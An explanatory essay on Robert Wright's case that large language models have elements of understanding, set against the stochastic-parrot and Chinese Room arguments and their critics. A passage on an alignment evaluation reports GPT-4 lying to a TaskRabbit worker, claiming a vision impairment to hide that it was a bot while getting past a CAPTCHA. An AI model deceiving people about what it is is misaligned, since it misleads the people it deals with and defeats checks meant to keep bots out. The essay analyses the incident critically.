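# Robert Wright's case that large language models understand, and the skeptics' replies

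## The stochastic parrot, the Chinese Room and how Wright entered the argument

Robert Wright is an American journalist and author who has argued since 2023 that large language models understand some of what they process. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment; ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. Wright credits the models only with "elements of understanding", meaning information processing that performs the same function as processing critical to understanding in the human brain. He takes no position on whether they have experiences. He has made the case in his NonZero newsletter, on his podcast and in *The God Test* (2026), his book about the wider consequences of artificial intelligence.

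Wright's view conflicts with two older positions. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no computer program can produce understanding merely by running. In 2021 four researchers argued that language models string words together by probability, without reference to meaning, and coined the name "stochastic parrot" for such a system. Wright treats the parrot label as derived from Searle's argument, though the researchers' argument has different premises from Searle's.

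### How a language model learns

A neural network is made of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and each connection between units has a numerical strength. Before training, these strengths are more or less random, and so is the output.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "John threw a ball for charity". The network receives the first five words, converted into numbers, and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The training program then measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If "charity" got 1 percent, the error is about 4.6, and if it got 50 percent, about 0.7. An algorithm calculates whether slightly raising or lowering the strength of each connection would have reduced the error, and adjusts it in that direction. The process repeats over a huge amount of text.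 In the NonZero Newsletter's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* (2024), Wright describes it as trial and error in which feedback about the size of each miss guides the changes. A trained network writes by choosing a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

Nobody tells the network what any word means. At first, it learns only from which strings of symbols tend to follow which others. Companies then train their chatbots further on sample dialogues and people's ratings of answers, but this stage doesn't supply definitions either. Wright points out that people still came up with the idea of representing words by vectors (lists of numbers) and invented the transformer, the network design behind the T in GPT. Training then determines the numbers in the vectors.

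None of this is in dispute. The disagreement is over what a network comes to contain when it gets good at the task.

### The stochastic parrot

The best-known sceptical answer is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Most of the paper concerns the energy and money that large models require, and the web text they are trained on, which is so vast that nobody can document the prejudices in it. The claim about meaning takes up a few pages in the middle.

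The authors define a language model by its training task, predicting strings. They list twelve models, all of which predate ChatGPT. The list runs from BERT (2019), with 340 million parameters (mostly connection strengths) and 16 gigabytes of training text, to Google's Switch-C (2021), with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. It includes OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and is the model most readers will recognise.

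Their theoretical argument starts from a view of language as a system of signs, each pairing a form with a meaning. The training data contain only the forms, so a system that learns from them has no access to meanings, however much text it processes. Bender and Alexander Koller had set out this reasoning in an earlier paper. The empirical support is that models of the BERT generation did well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions, which experimenters could show by removing the cues. That evidence is limited to particular models and tests, but the theoretical argument, if it is sound, covers every model that learns from text alone, including those built after 2021.

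Bender and colleagues then explain why the output still seems meaningful. When people talk, each keeps track of what the other believes and intends, and readers do the same with authors they have never met. They carry this habit over to machine text and supply the coherence themselves. Bender and colleagues argue that the machine has no intent to communicate and no model of the world or the reader. A language model is "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They had practical reasons to care about the illusion, including the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software rendered his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so nothing in it suggested a mistake.

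The claim that text contains only form is distinct from the claim that a system trained on it operates without reference to meaning and without a model of anything. Wright accepts something close to the first claim but denies that the second follows from it.

### Searle's room

Searle (1932–2025) taught philosophy at Berkeley, and he was writing about programs quite unlike LLMs. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written software that answered questions about short stories using "scripts", stored descriptions of how a situation such as a restaurant meal usually goes. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a person who is asked will answer no, and a program of Schank's type could do the same. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds,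 Brains, and Programs*, named this position "strong AI" and set out to refute it. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and a third, with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he hands back answers and the English rules the program. (The three batches copy the structure of Schank's software; Searle's later retellings reduce them to boxes of symbols and a book of instructions.) With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker.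 To the people outside, he answers questions about stories equally well in Chinese and English, but he understands only the English.

Searle argues that in the room he has everything a computer gets from running the program, namely the inputs, the rules and the outputs, yet he does not understand Chinese. Running the program is therefore not enough for him or a computer to understand Chinese. A cleverer program would make no difference, because a person could follow any purely formal rules with just as little understanding. Searle applies this conclusion to any simulation of the mind by a program, and he does not allow that a computer might understand a little. He remarks that he understands German partially, while the computer's understanding "is zero". This contradicts Wright, who claims only some elements of understanding for LLMs and expects more to develop.

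Searle argued that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics". They have rules for handling symbols by their form, but nothing that gives the symbols meaning. A computer asked for 2 plus 2 will print "4" with no idea that "4" means 4. In his view, the symbols lack what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something, and any intentionality they seem to have is in the minds of the programmers and users. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted the brain as a machine, but he held that a thinking machine needs the brain's causal powers and that a program alone can't provide them.

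The journal printed the paper with 27 commentaries (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Chinese Room Argument*), and the debate has continued since. By 2010 Searle was describing the argument as a proof about consciousness as well as intentionality. According to the encyclopedia, the 1980 argument does not directly support that shift. Wright makes the same complaint but slightly overstates it by writing that the paper never mentions consciousness. Searle uses the word in passing when he grants that some chemistry other than ours might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it", though his argument does not rely on it.

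### What Wright assumed in 1983

Three years after Searle's paper, Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton by telephone while researching an article on artificial intelligence for *The Wilson Quarterly*. Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, was then an obscure computer scientist with a minority view. Most of the field worked "top down", as Wright put it in the article, programming machines to reason by manipulating strings of symbols under formal rules. Schank's scripts were an example of this approach. Hinton worked "bottom up", with neural networks. The article appeared in the winter 1984 issue and did not mention Hinton.

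To illustrate the bottom-up approach, Wright used a model by another researcher, Jerome Feldman, and the sentence "John threw a ball for charity". Someone who hears only the first four words pictures a man hurling a round object, but with the last two words he becomes the host of a dance. In Feldman's model, each sense of "throw" has its own node, which can get support from nodes for other parts of the sentence. The "hurl" node gets support from the node for a spherical ball, and the "host" node gets it from the node for a dance. "Charity" breaks the tie because the dance node has a link to the charity node, charity balls being common, while the spherical ball node has none. The "host", "dance" and "charity" nodes form a coalition and suppress the rival reading.

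Wright assumed that engineers who already knew English would link "dance" to "charity" by setting up a node for each sense of each word and adjusting the connections. When he returned to the example in 2023, in the NonZero Newsletter's *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power*, he admitted that he did not know whether Feldman's model really worked that way. *The God Test* omits this reservation, but the omission matters little, because the mistake he is admitting is his own expectation about where meaning would have to come from. He finds the same expectation in the field's founding document, the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

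An LLM gets no such help. If it learns to raise the probability of "charity" after "John threw a ball for", it does so without anyone telling it that "ball" has two meanings. Hinton had published a small demonstration of this kind of learning by 1986. As Wright recounts it, a network of ninety units learned facts about family trees, and its internal activity came to separate "niece" and "sister" from "nephew" and "brother", although nobody had given it the concept of gender. Wright's assumption was therefore already doubtful three years after the interview, but he held on to it for about four decades.

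### From GPT-4 to *The God Test*

Wright's change of mind began with research for a different book, on cognitive empathy, his term for the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Psychologists call this theory of mind. In the spring of 2023 he gave OpenAI's new GPT-4 a scene in which a student answers a question in class and the teacher says they have heard worse answers but can't remember when. Wright asked what the student was feeling, then what the classmates were feeling, and finally what was going on in a classmate who was attracted to the humiliated student's girlfriend. GPT-4's last reply began with "schadenfreude". Wright published the exchange in the NonZero Newsletter around the end of March, under the title *ChatGPT is capable of cognitive empathy!*.

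Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, reports that the model gave a one-word answer, schadenfreude. In the transcript, schadenfreude is the first of five suggestions, followed by opportunism, sympathy, indifference and worry about the girlfriend. A list that includes both gloating and indifference is weaker evidence of insight than a single well-chosen word. Still, the model's explanation of schadenfreude was apt, since it said the embarrassment might lower the rival's standing and make the girlfriend reconsider. Wright was cautious at this stage, writing that the model behaved as if it represented another person's mind and that the behaviour was what mattered. On 4 April he recorded *How Human is AI?* (2023) with Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist who had been giving GPT models theory-of-mind tests, and the two discussed whether such models build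 representations of concepts.

By May Wright was making a claim about what happens inside the models. He had reread his 1984 article and watched a 2018 lecture by Hinton, partly about translation. Hinton described a network that turns a sentence in one language into a "thought" and then turns the thought into a sentence in another. He used "thought" to mean a pattern of activity across many neurons, which a vector can represent. Training puts the vector for "Tuesday" close to the one for "Wednesday" and far from the one for "although", based on what the words mean rather than how they sound. Hinton said such a system works best when it starts with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". He then corrected himself, saying that it has a great deal of linguistic knowledge but "it wasn't put in by people".

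Wright decided that he had been "off by 180 degrees", as he puts it in the book. His essay *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power* came out in the first week of May 2023, just after *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google to warn about AI. Wright wrote that describing LLMs as "stochastic parrots" or "fancy auto-complete" was roughly accurate as far as it went, since the models do pick up statistical patterns, but 180 degrees misleading if people inferred that the models have no conception of what words mean. He admitted that he had little technical knowledge ("I couldn't define a vector to save my life") and did not know how much of Hinton's account was established and how much was informed guesswork. The essay does not mention Searle. The parrot label was also the opening topic of Wright's *How Does AI Work?* (2023), a conversation with Timothy Nguyen of Google that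 he recorded on 27 June.

Wright turned his criticism to Searle the following winter. On 13 February 2024 he recorded *Does AI Understand Things?* with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, and put it to him that the Chinese Room argument was dead. In *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, which followed on 22 February, Wright quotes the computer scientist Pat Hayes's definition of cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle, and announces that the project has succeeded. He now presents "stochastic parrots" and "fancy auto-complete" as phrases that Searle's "intellectual heirs" use.

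Wright himself traces the stochastic parrot argument back to Searle's. Bender and colleagues do not name Searle in their argument, which is narrower than his in one respect. It assumes that the training data contain only text, so it does not cover a model that also learns from images. Searle's argument applies to any program, whatever its input. Answering one argument therefore does not necessarily answer the other.

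In the NonZero Newsletter essay, Wright also uses the Chinese Room in a way that Searle did not intend. He observes that an LLM at the start of training is like the man in the room, because it must take in and produce symbols that mean nothing to it. But the LLM lacks the rule book that gives the man the right answers, so it has to develop a substitute. Wright thinks it develops a map of meaning, a many-dimensional space in which words with similar meanings lie close together.

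*The God Test* came out on 23 June 2026. Its second chapter recounts the 1983 mistake, and its fifth, "The Elements of Understanding", reuses part of the 2024 essay. A short version, Wright's *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026), ran in *Fortune* the next day.

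## Wright's argument that language models have elements of understanding

Wright's argument depends on what he means by understanding. In his February 2024 NonZero Newsletter essay, he first defines it loosely as processing information in broadly the way a human brain does while its owner has the experience of understanding. He then defines it more precisely as using structures of information processing that are "functionally comparable" to the ones critical to understanding in the human brain. Two structures are comparable in this sense if they do the same job, even by different means.

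The definition mentions experience only to pick out the relevant brain processes, so a machine can meet it without having any experiences. Wright leaves consciousness out because he thinks nobody can tell whether a computer has it, even by asking it. In his *Transcript of "A Chat with ChatGPT-4"* (2023), GPT-4 denied having experiences, and Wright replied that a conscious model would also deny having them if its training texts led it to. In the essay he says that anyone who makes consciousness a condition of understanding has made their view immune to counterargument. He prefers to ask how the processing inside an LLM compares with that inside a brain, a question research could answer.

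Wright does not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. A system has an element of understanding if it contains a structure functionally comparable to one that is critical to understanding in the human brain.
2. Connecting words to their meanings is critical to human understanding, so the brain has some structure that does it.
3. During training, an LLM builds a map that places words according to the properties of the things they stand for.
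4. The LLM uses this map to produce its output, so the map connects words to meanings for the LLM as some structure in the brain does for a person.
5. A multimodal model, which takes in images or sound as well as text, also connects words to the things they stand for.
6. Therefore LLMs have some elements of understanding, and multimodal LLMs have more of them than text-only ones.

Wright claims only that LLMs have some elements of understanding. He writes that they "definitely haven't replicated all the elements of human understanding" and are bad at some reasoning that people find elementary. He thinks they have about as many elements as one would expect at this stage of their development. He also grants that refuting Searle's argument does not prove Searle wrong about machines, and means only that people who share Searle's conclusion need another argument for it.

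### Semantic space

To explain the map, Wright draws a graph of animals. The horizontal axis is lethality and the vertical axis is speed. He puts the rattlesnake at (8,3), the tiger at (10,10) and the scorpion at (5,2). Each pair of numbers is a small vector, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between any two animals:

- Rattlesnake to scorpion: √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2
- Rattlesnake to tiger: √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3
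- Tiger to scorpion: √(5² + 8²) ≈ 9.4

The rattlesnake is much closer to the scorpion than to the tiger. On lethality alone, it would be closer to the tiger, which is 2 points away, than to the scorpion, which is 3 points away. Which words count as similar therefore depends on which properties the map includes.

Wright suggests size as a third axis, and more axes can represent more properties. A person asked what a tiger is might say that it has four legs and striped fur, runs fast, and kills and eats large animals. Each of these properties could have its own axis, even yes-or-no ones like having stripes. The vector for "tiger" would then hold the same information as the person's description, which is why Wright thinks it serves the same function as the person's knowledge of the word. He calls this arrangement "semantic space". In an LLM's semantic space, "shoe" is closer to "boot" than either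 is to "tree".

The graph is much simpler than an LLM's vectors, which contain thousands of numbers. Wright chose lethality and speed as the axes and scored each animal by hand. In an LLM, training sets all the numbers, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent. Wright notes that some of the dimensions have nothing to do with meaning.

A feature such as lethality could also be a direction running diagonally across many axes instead of having its own axis. A deadlier animal would then differ from a milder one by a little on each of them. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts the simplest scheme, in which each thing has its own computing unit, with schemes like this that have no such one-to-one match. A reader's comment under Wright's May 2023 essay in the NonZero Newsletter gives a well-known example of a direction with meaning.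 Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The direction from male to female is roughly the same for monarchs as for other people.

Wright's map also gives each word a single fixed position. The position for "ball" would have to cover both dances and round objects, so the map could not show which meaning applies in his own example of John throwing a ball for charity. An LLM starts with one vector for each word or word fragment, but recalculates it layer by layer using the surrounding words. By the later layers, "ball" in a sentence about charity has a different vector from "ball" in a sentence about tennis. This helps Wright's case, because people also use context to work out what an ambiguous word means.

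### Hinton's family trees

Wright's main evidence that a network can find features unaided is an experiment in Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). Hinton drew two family trees with the same structure, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. Using twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, he could state 104 facts about them. The network received a person and a relationship and had to switch on the output units for the right people. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", for example, it had to switch on two units, one for each of Colin's aunts.

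Each person and each relationship had its own input unit. Hinton deliberately chose this encoding so that the input gave no hint that any two people were more alike than any other two. The information then had to pass through two groups of six units, one for the person and one for the relationship. Six units are too few to give each of the 24 people a separate unit, so the network had to describe people by combinations of features.

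Hinton trained it on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and then looked at what the six person units responded to. Some tracked properties that weren't stated in any of the facts. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked a person's generation, with middling activity for the middle generation, and another tracked the branch of the family.

The result for gender is more complicated than Wright's account suggests. One of the six relationship units separated female relationships from male ones, but none of the person units recorded whether a person was male or female. Hinton attributed this to the relationship word, which already settles the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman whether she is Colin's aunt or his sister's, so knowing Colin's sex doesn't help the network find her. Hinton thought that adding a relationship such as "spouse" would have made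 the network more likely to record a person's sex. The network learned the features that helped with its task, but not a person's sex, which anyone looking at the family trees would notice. If LLMs are similar, they will represent a feature of the world only to the extent that it helps them predict text.

Hinton also tested the four facts he had held back. He trained the network twice from different starting points, and it got all four right the first time and three the second. Eight answers are a small sample, but a system that only recorded which names went together would have got them wrong. In each test, the training data had never paired the person with the correct answer, but had paired that person with other people.

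This counts against the idea that learning from strings of symbols can yield only a record of which symbols occur together. Hinton proposed describing each unit by the set of people that activated it, which avoided "awkward questions about whether the network really understands what old means". He did not say that the network understood anything. Wright tries to answer those questions with his functional definition.

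### From words to things

Wright thinks an LLM connects words to meaning in two ways. The first is the map, which relates words to one another and associates each with properties of the thing it stands for. He imagines Searle objecting that this is still only a set of relations among words. The map puts "apple" closer to "banana" than to "Appalachia", but nothing on it is attached to an actual apple. Wright doesn't try to settle whether the map alone amounts to intentionality. ("Beats me!" he writes.)

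Wright relies on the connection between words and images in multimodal models. If a user points a phone's camera at an apple and asks what it is, the model will answer correctly. It can also explain that an apple is a fruit and suggest desserts to make with it. Wright says that such a model, unlike the system in Searle's room, "would know an apple if it met one on the street". He argues that if a person looked at the apple and gave the same answers, Searle would say that the person understood. Critics dispute whether processing a picture of an apple connects a model to apples in the way that understanding requires.

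Wright also uses the map to contrast a trained network with Searle's rule book. The rules in the room turn one string of unknown characters directly into another. Nothing in the man's head or the book puts the character for "apple" near the one for "banana". An LLM turns the incoming words into positions on its map and uses those positions to produce the reply. Wright calls this step "semantic intermediation", and he thinks Searle wrongly assumed that all programs must lack it because the programs of his day did.

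Wright has shown that an LLM contains a map that the rule book lacks, but Searle's argument can still be applied to LLMs. The map consists of numbers, and a patient enough person could do the arithmetic by hand without knowing what any of the numbers stood for. Wright therefore needs his functional definition to call the map an element of understanding.

### Training and natural selection

In *The God Test*, Wright also argues that networks develop structures comparable to the brain's because they "reinvent" features of the human mind, meaning that they build structures that perform the same functions, whether or not in the same way. He concedes that nobody really knows how the brain links words to meanings, though some psychologists think it uses something like a semantic space. His argument requires only that the brain does link them.

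He attributes the reinvention to training, which he describes as a kind of natural selection. Children learn their local language quickly because evolution has already equipped them for language, and Wright assumes that this equipment includes a system for representing meanings. An LLM starts without such a system and has to develop one during the same months in which it learns the language. Training therefore compresses much of human evolution as well as much of childhood. Wright told Lichtenberg in an interview that a network "will kind of reverse engineer the human mind", but added that he hadn't heard many AI researchers put it in those words.

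Natural selection and training both build complex structures through many small changes, and neither needs a designer who knows in advance what the structures will be. But the changes come about very differently. In natural selection, mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, and the individuals that happen to carry useful ones tend to leave more offspring. Training usually adjusts a single network and calculates each adjustment.

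The standard method is back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, presented as a way to reduce the difference between a network's actual output and the desired one. For the family trees, Hinton measured the total error E as

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the activity of an output unit, d is the activity it should have had, and the sum covers every output unit in every example. The method works backwards from the output to find how E would respond to a small change in each connection strength w. In the simplest version it then changes each strength by

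Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. The larger a connection's effect on the error, the larger the change. Hinton describes the procedure as entirely deterministic. Chance entered only through the starting strengths, which he picked at random between −0.3 and 0.3. LLM training involves more chance than that, for instance in the order of the texts, but it still calculates the adjustments from the error. Wright remarks in his 2024 essay that the modifications "aren't entirely random", which is a considerable understatement. Hinton's own comparison was with a ball bearing rolling downhill through a liquid.

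Wright can give up blind variation without giving up his main point. A process that improves a network's performance on human language may produce structures that do the same jobs as those in the brain, whether it calculates its steps or finds them by chance. Calculation also helps explain the speed that impresses him, because each connection gets its own correction at every step, whereas an animal's survival and reproduction provide only one overall result for all its genes.

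The difference in goals is a bigger problem for the analogy. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, while the first and longest stage of an LLM's training rewards it for predicting text. Since people wrote the text, predicting it well may require much of what people know. But it need not require every function of the brain, just as Hinton's task did not require the network to record Colin's sex. Wright writes that it is "not clear" which brain functions networks could not replicate in principle. He may be right, but the analogy gives little reason to expect that training on text will produce all of them.

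### The classroom and TaskRabbit

Before he knew about vectors, Wright had come to believe that the models had something like understanding because of how GPT-4 behaved. In his classroom test, GPT-4 suggested schadenfreude as one reaction a student might have to a romantic rival's humiliation. In May 2023 he wrote that the only explanation he could see for such answers, other than magic, was that the model was drawing on representations of concepts. In the 2026 *Fortune* excerpt, he was "convinced" that LLMs have cognitive empathy.

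Another possible explanation is that the model learned what people usually write about jealous rivals, who are common in fiction and advice columns, without working out anything about this particular student. Earlier in the conversation, GPT-4 wrote something similar about itself, that it had no true theory of mind and relied on patterns in descriptions of thoughts and feelings. Its statements about itself are no more reliable on this subject than on consciousness. Wright replied that people also rely only on outward signs, such as speech and expressions, when they judge what someone else is thinking.

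Wright then tried a second scene, which gets less attention in his writing. A woman sits crying on the kerb of a suburban street where several police cars are parked. She says that she didn't mean to do it, that she knows "you think this couldn't possibly have been an accident", and that she would never do such a thing however angry someone made her. GPT-4 sensibly guessed that an argument had got out of hand and someone or something had been harmed. But it also quoted "this couldn't possibly have been an accident" as the woman's own claim, when she was describing what her listeners believed. Theory of mind involves keeping one person's beliefs separate from another's, yet Wright did not mention the mistake. Neither this one mistake nor the one apt answer about schadenfreude proves whether GPT-4 had the ability.

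Wright gave Lichtenberg a more recent example from his own treatment for throat cancer. Several chatbots read a confusing scan report as a sign of something worth investigating. Anthropic's Claude suggested that the radiologist had left out the word "no" before "abnormalities found", but only after Wright pointed out that the sentence was strange. Claude had to go against the report's literal wording to suggest this.

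His other main example from 2023 involves TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 was using a worker there to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. Wright argued in the NonZero Newsletter that GPT-4 could not have deceived the worker without some model of the worker's mind, since it had to realise that the truth would make the worker less likely to help.

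In the *Fortune* excerpt, Wright mistakenly credits this test to researchers at Microsoft. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it was run by the Alignment Research Center, which had early access to the model and whose evaluation team has since become a separate organisation, METR. Microsoft researchers did test GPT-4's theory of mind that spring, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on Kosinski's work. Wright covered both studies in a 2023 newsletter article and credited the TaskRabbit test only to "researchers", so he probably confused the two later.

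ARC Evals' own account, *The TaskRabbit example*, includes a log of the exchange and shows more human help than Wright's version does. The researchers had told the model to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and had given it a false name, Mary Brown. One of them operated the web browser on its instructions. When the model ran into a CAPTCHA and proposed passing it to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that idea with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, and asked about robots only after a second appeared. The deception didn't achieve much, because the second CAPTCHA had timed out by the time the model tried to enter the worker's answer.

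Nobody suggested the lie, however. Before replying, the model wrote that it had to hide being a robot and should "make up an excuse". In the log, this reasoning comes before the lie, although the excerpt could be read as saying that the researchers got it out of the model afterwards. The log's order helps Wright's case because it means the model did not invent the reasoning later to explain its reply. The excuse also answered the worker's question well.

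The prompt had made that excuse easier to find by telling the model that it could not process images, and a vision impairment is the nearest human equivalent. The model also wrote nothing about what the worker believed or would do on learning the truth. Wright infers that part, which is natural because an excuse is only needed if the truth would cause trouble. But a model could also have learned from its training text that bots hide what they are when someone asks about CAPTCHAs. OpenAI's report warns that its examples are cherry-picked, and a single conversation is not enough to tell which explanation is right. That would take testing many versions of the scene, with small changes to what each person knows, or examining the network's internal activity.

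## The skeptics' objections and how far they are answered

### Form without meaning

In 2020, Bender and Koller illustrated their argument about form and meaning with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

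The octopus manages small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with the kind of praise B used to send. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The cable carries only the expressions. The octopus's earlier replies seemed meaningful because A made sense of them. Bender kept to this position after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023), a set of lecture slides, includes a part on "why language models don't 'understand'".

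One reply is that text contains information about the world, because the people who wrote it were describing the world. A reader commenting on Wright's May 2023 essay at NonZero pointed out that subtracting the vector for "England" from the one for "London" and adding the one for "France" gives roughly the vector for "Paris", so the vectors preserve a relation between real cities and real countries. An octopus that had read as much as an LLM would also have come across plenty of advice about bears. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, a version of A's plea for help with a bear and got useless answers, but today's chatbots give sensible ones. The octopus story is therefore wrong about what a system can do after learning mainly from text. It may still be right about meaning, since Bender can say that the chatbot is recombining the advice of people who knew what bears were.

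Another reply is that current models learn from more than text. Bender and Koller limited their claim to training on form alone, and accepted that a system with other kinds of data might learn some meaning. Many models now train on images and sound. People's ratings of answers also give a model information about what users wanted, which is close to what Bender and Koller mean by communicative intent. This reply puts most current chatbots outside the argument's scope, but it doesn't answer the objection for a model trained only on text.

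The question of how much contact with the world a system would need resembles one that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and his colleagues studied in 2016. They treated dictionaries as networks, with a link from each defining word to the word it helps define. They repeatedly removed words that defined no others, which left about 10 percent of the dictionary. The smallest set of words that could define all the rest was about 1 percent of the dictionary. Someone who had learned those words by seeing and handling things could in principle learn the others from definitions, but someone who knew none of them would keep looking up one unknown word after another without learning what any of them meant.

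William Benzon, who writes about literature and cognition, drew on this study in 2026 to argue that Wright underrates relations among words. Wright is unsure whether the map alone gives a model intentionality, and he relies on pictures to connect words to things. If only 1 percent of the vocabulary has to be learned through contact with the world, relations among words can supply most of the meaning. This criticism strengthens Wright's case for multimodal models, which would need to connect only a small part of their vocabulary to images. It doesn't help the case for text-only models, which lack the contact with the world that even the 1 percent requires. The study also concerns what definitions could achieve in principle, and a network doesn't learn its vectors from definitions alone.

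### Did the machines discover meaning?

In Finite Ape's review of *The God Test* (2026), the blogger accepts that vectors capture something of what words mean, but denies Wright's claim that the machine found a way to do this "somehow, on its own". In 1950 the linguist Martin Joos had already defined the meaning of a unit of language by how probable it is to occur with other units. In 1957 J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", and Charles Osgood proposed representing meanings as vectors. By the early 2000s, researchers were training neural networks to learn such vectors through tasks much like next-word prediction. The blogger raised this with Wright at an online meeting months before the book came out, but probably too late to change the draft.

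The reviewer makes the same complaint about vision. Some networks learn to detect edges, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and Wright offers this as an example of machines arriving at the brain's solutions. But engineers based the design of these networks partly on what biologists knew about the visual cortex, so the resemblance is weaker evidence that the networks arrived at the solution independently.

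These are good corrections to Wright's history, but his premise about the map still holds. The reviewer agrees that nobody chose the numbers by hand, and a map can represent meanings whether or not its designers hoped it would. The objection about copying is also weaker for language, because nobody knows enough about how the brain represents meanings to have copied it into an LLM. The reviewer even grants some convergence in vision, since edge detectors encode natural images efficiently in an animal or a machine.

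### The camera and the robot

In his 1980 paper, Searle had already answered an argument much like Wright's multimodal one. Researchers at Yale had suggested what philosophers call the robot reply, which puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs so that it can perceive and act. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. In a version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the camera's output reaches him as binary digits on a ticker tape, which gives him more work but doesn't help him understand.

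Wright's phone camera is in the same position as the robot's, because a multimodal model receives the image of the apple as numbers and does arithmetic on them. Wright's 2024 essay relies on comparing the model with a person who says the same things about an apple, and does not mention the robot reply or Searle's answer to it. Searle had also rejected this sort of comparison. He agreed that people would attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a human, but thought they should stop doing so once they learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

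Wright therefore needs a defence of the robot reply, and several philosophers have offered one. Jerry Fodor argued in 1980 that a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have beliefs about it. A man passing symbols along inside the robot's head might be the wrong kind of connection, but that doesn't mean every kind would fail. Many philosophers at the time were coming to think that words refer to things partly because of causal links between the two. On that view the man's ignorance doesn't matter, because he is only one part of the link.

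The encyclopedia describes a variation in which someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it names an old friend standing in front of it. Someone then telephones Searle inside and asks him the same question in English, and he complains that he sees only the same four walls. We can infer little from his ignorance of the friend about whether the robot can refer to the friend. Searle usually responded to such arguments by imagining that he had memorised the whole program and did everything in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant. His critics answer that a second mind, or at least a second system that understands, could exist in the same head without his knowing.

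Wright's multimodal step therefore works only if one accepts a theory of meaning that Searle rejected and Wright does not argue for. Even then, a chatbot that processes a photograph has less contact with the world than the robot. The philosopher Tim Crane, quoted in the New Statesman (2024), thinks understanding takes more than computation. He says that if the Chinese Room also had limbs and sense organs, it would be less obvious that it lacked understanding. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which causal connections were the right ones. An image model might have them, but Wright's apple example doesn't show that it does.

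### The Chinese gym

Wright also suggests that Searle was misled by the AI of his day, which ran on explicit rules. This is partly true, since Searle accepted in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) that he had designed the Chinese Room with traditional AI in mind. But even in 1980 he had considered a program that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined water pipes in place of the neurons, with the man in the room opening and closing valves according to instructions. He said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

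The 1990 article addressed neural networks. Searle imagined a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of a unit or connection in a network. Together they produce correct answers in Chinese, but Searle saw no way for the group to learn what the words meant. He added that one man working through the steps one at a time could compute anything the gym could. So if the man in the room gains no understanding from the computation, the gym doesn't either.

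Searle set out the argument behind both stories as three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs are neither the same thing as minds nor enough to produce them.

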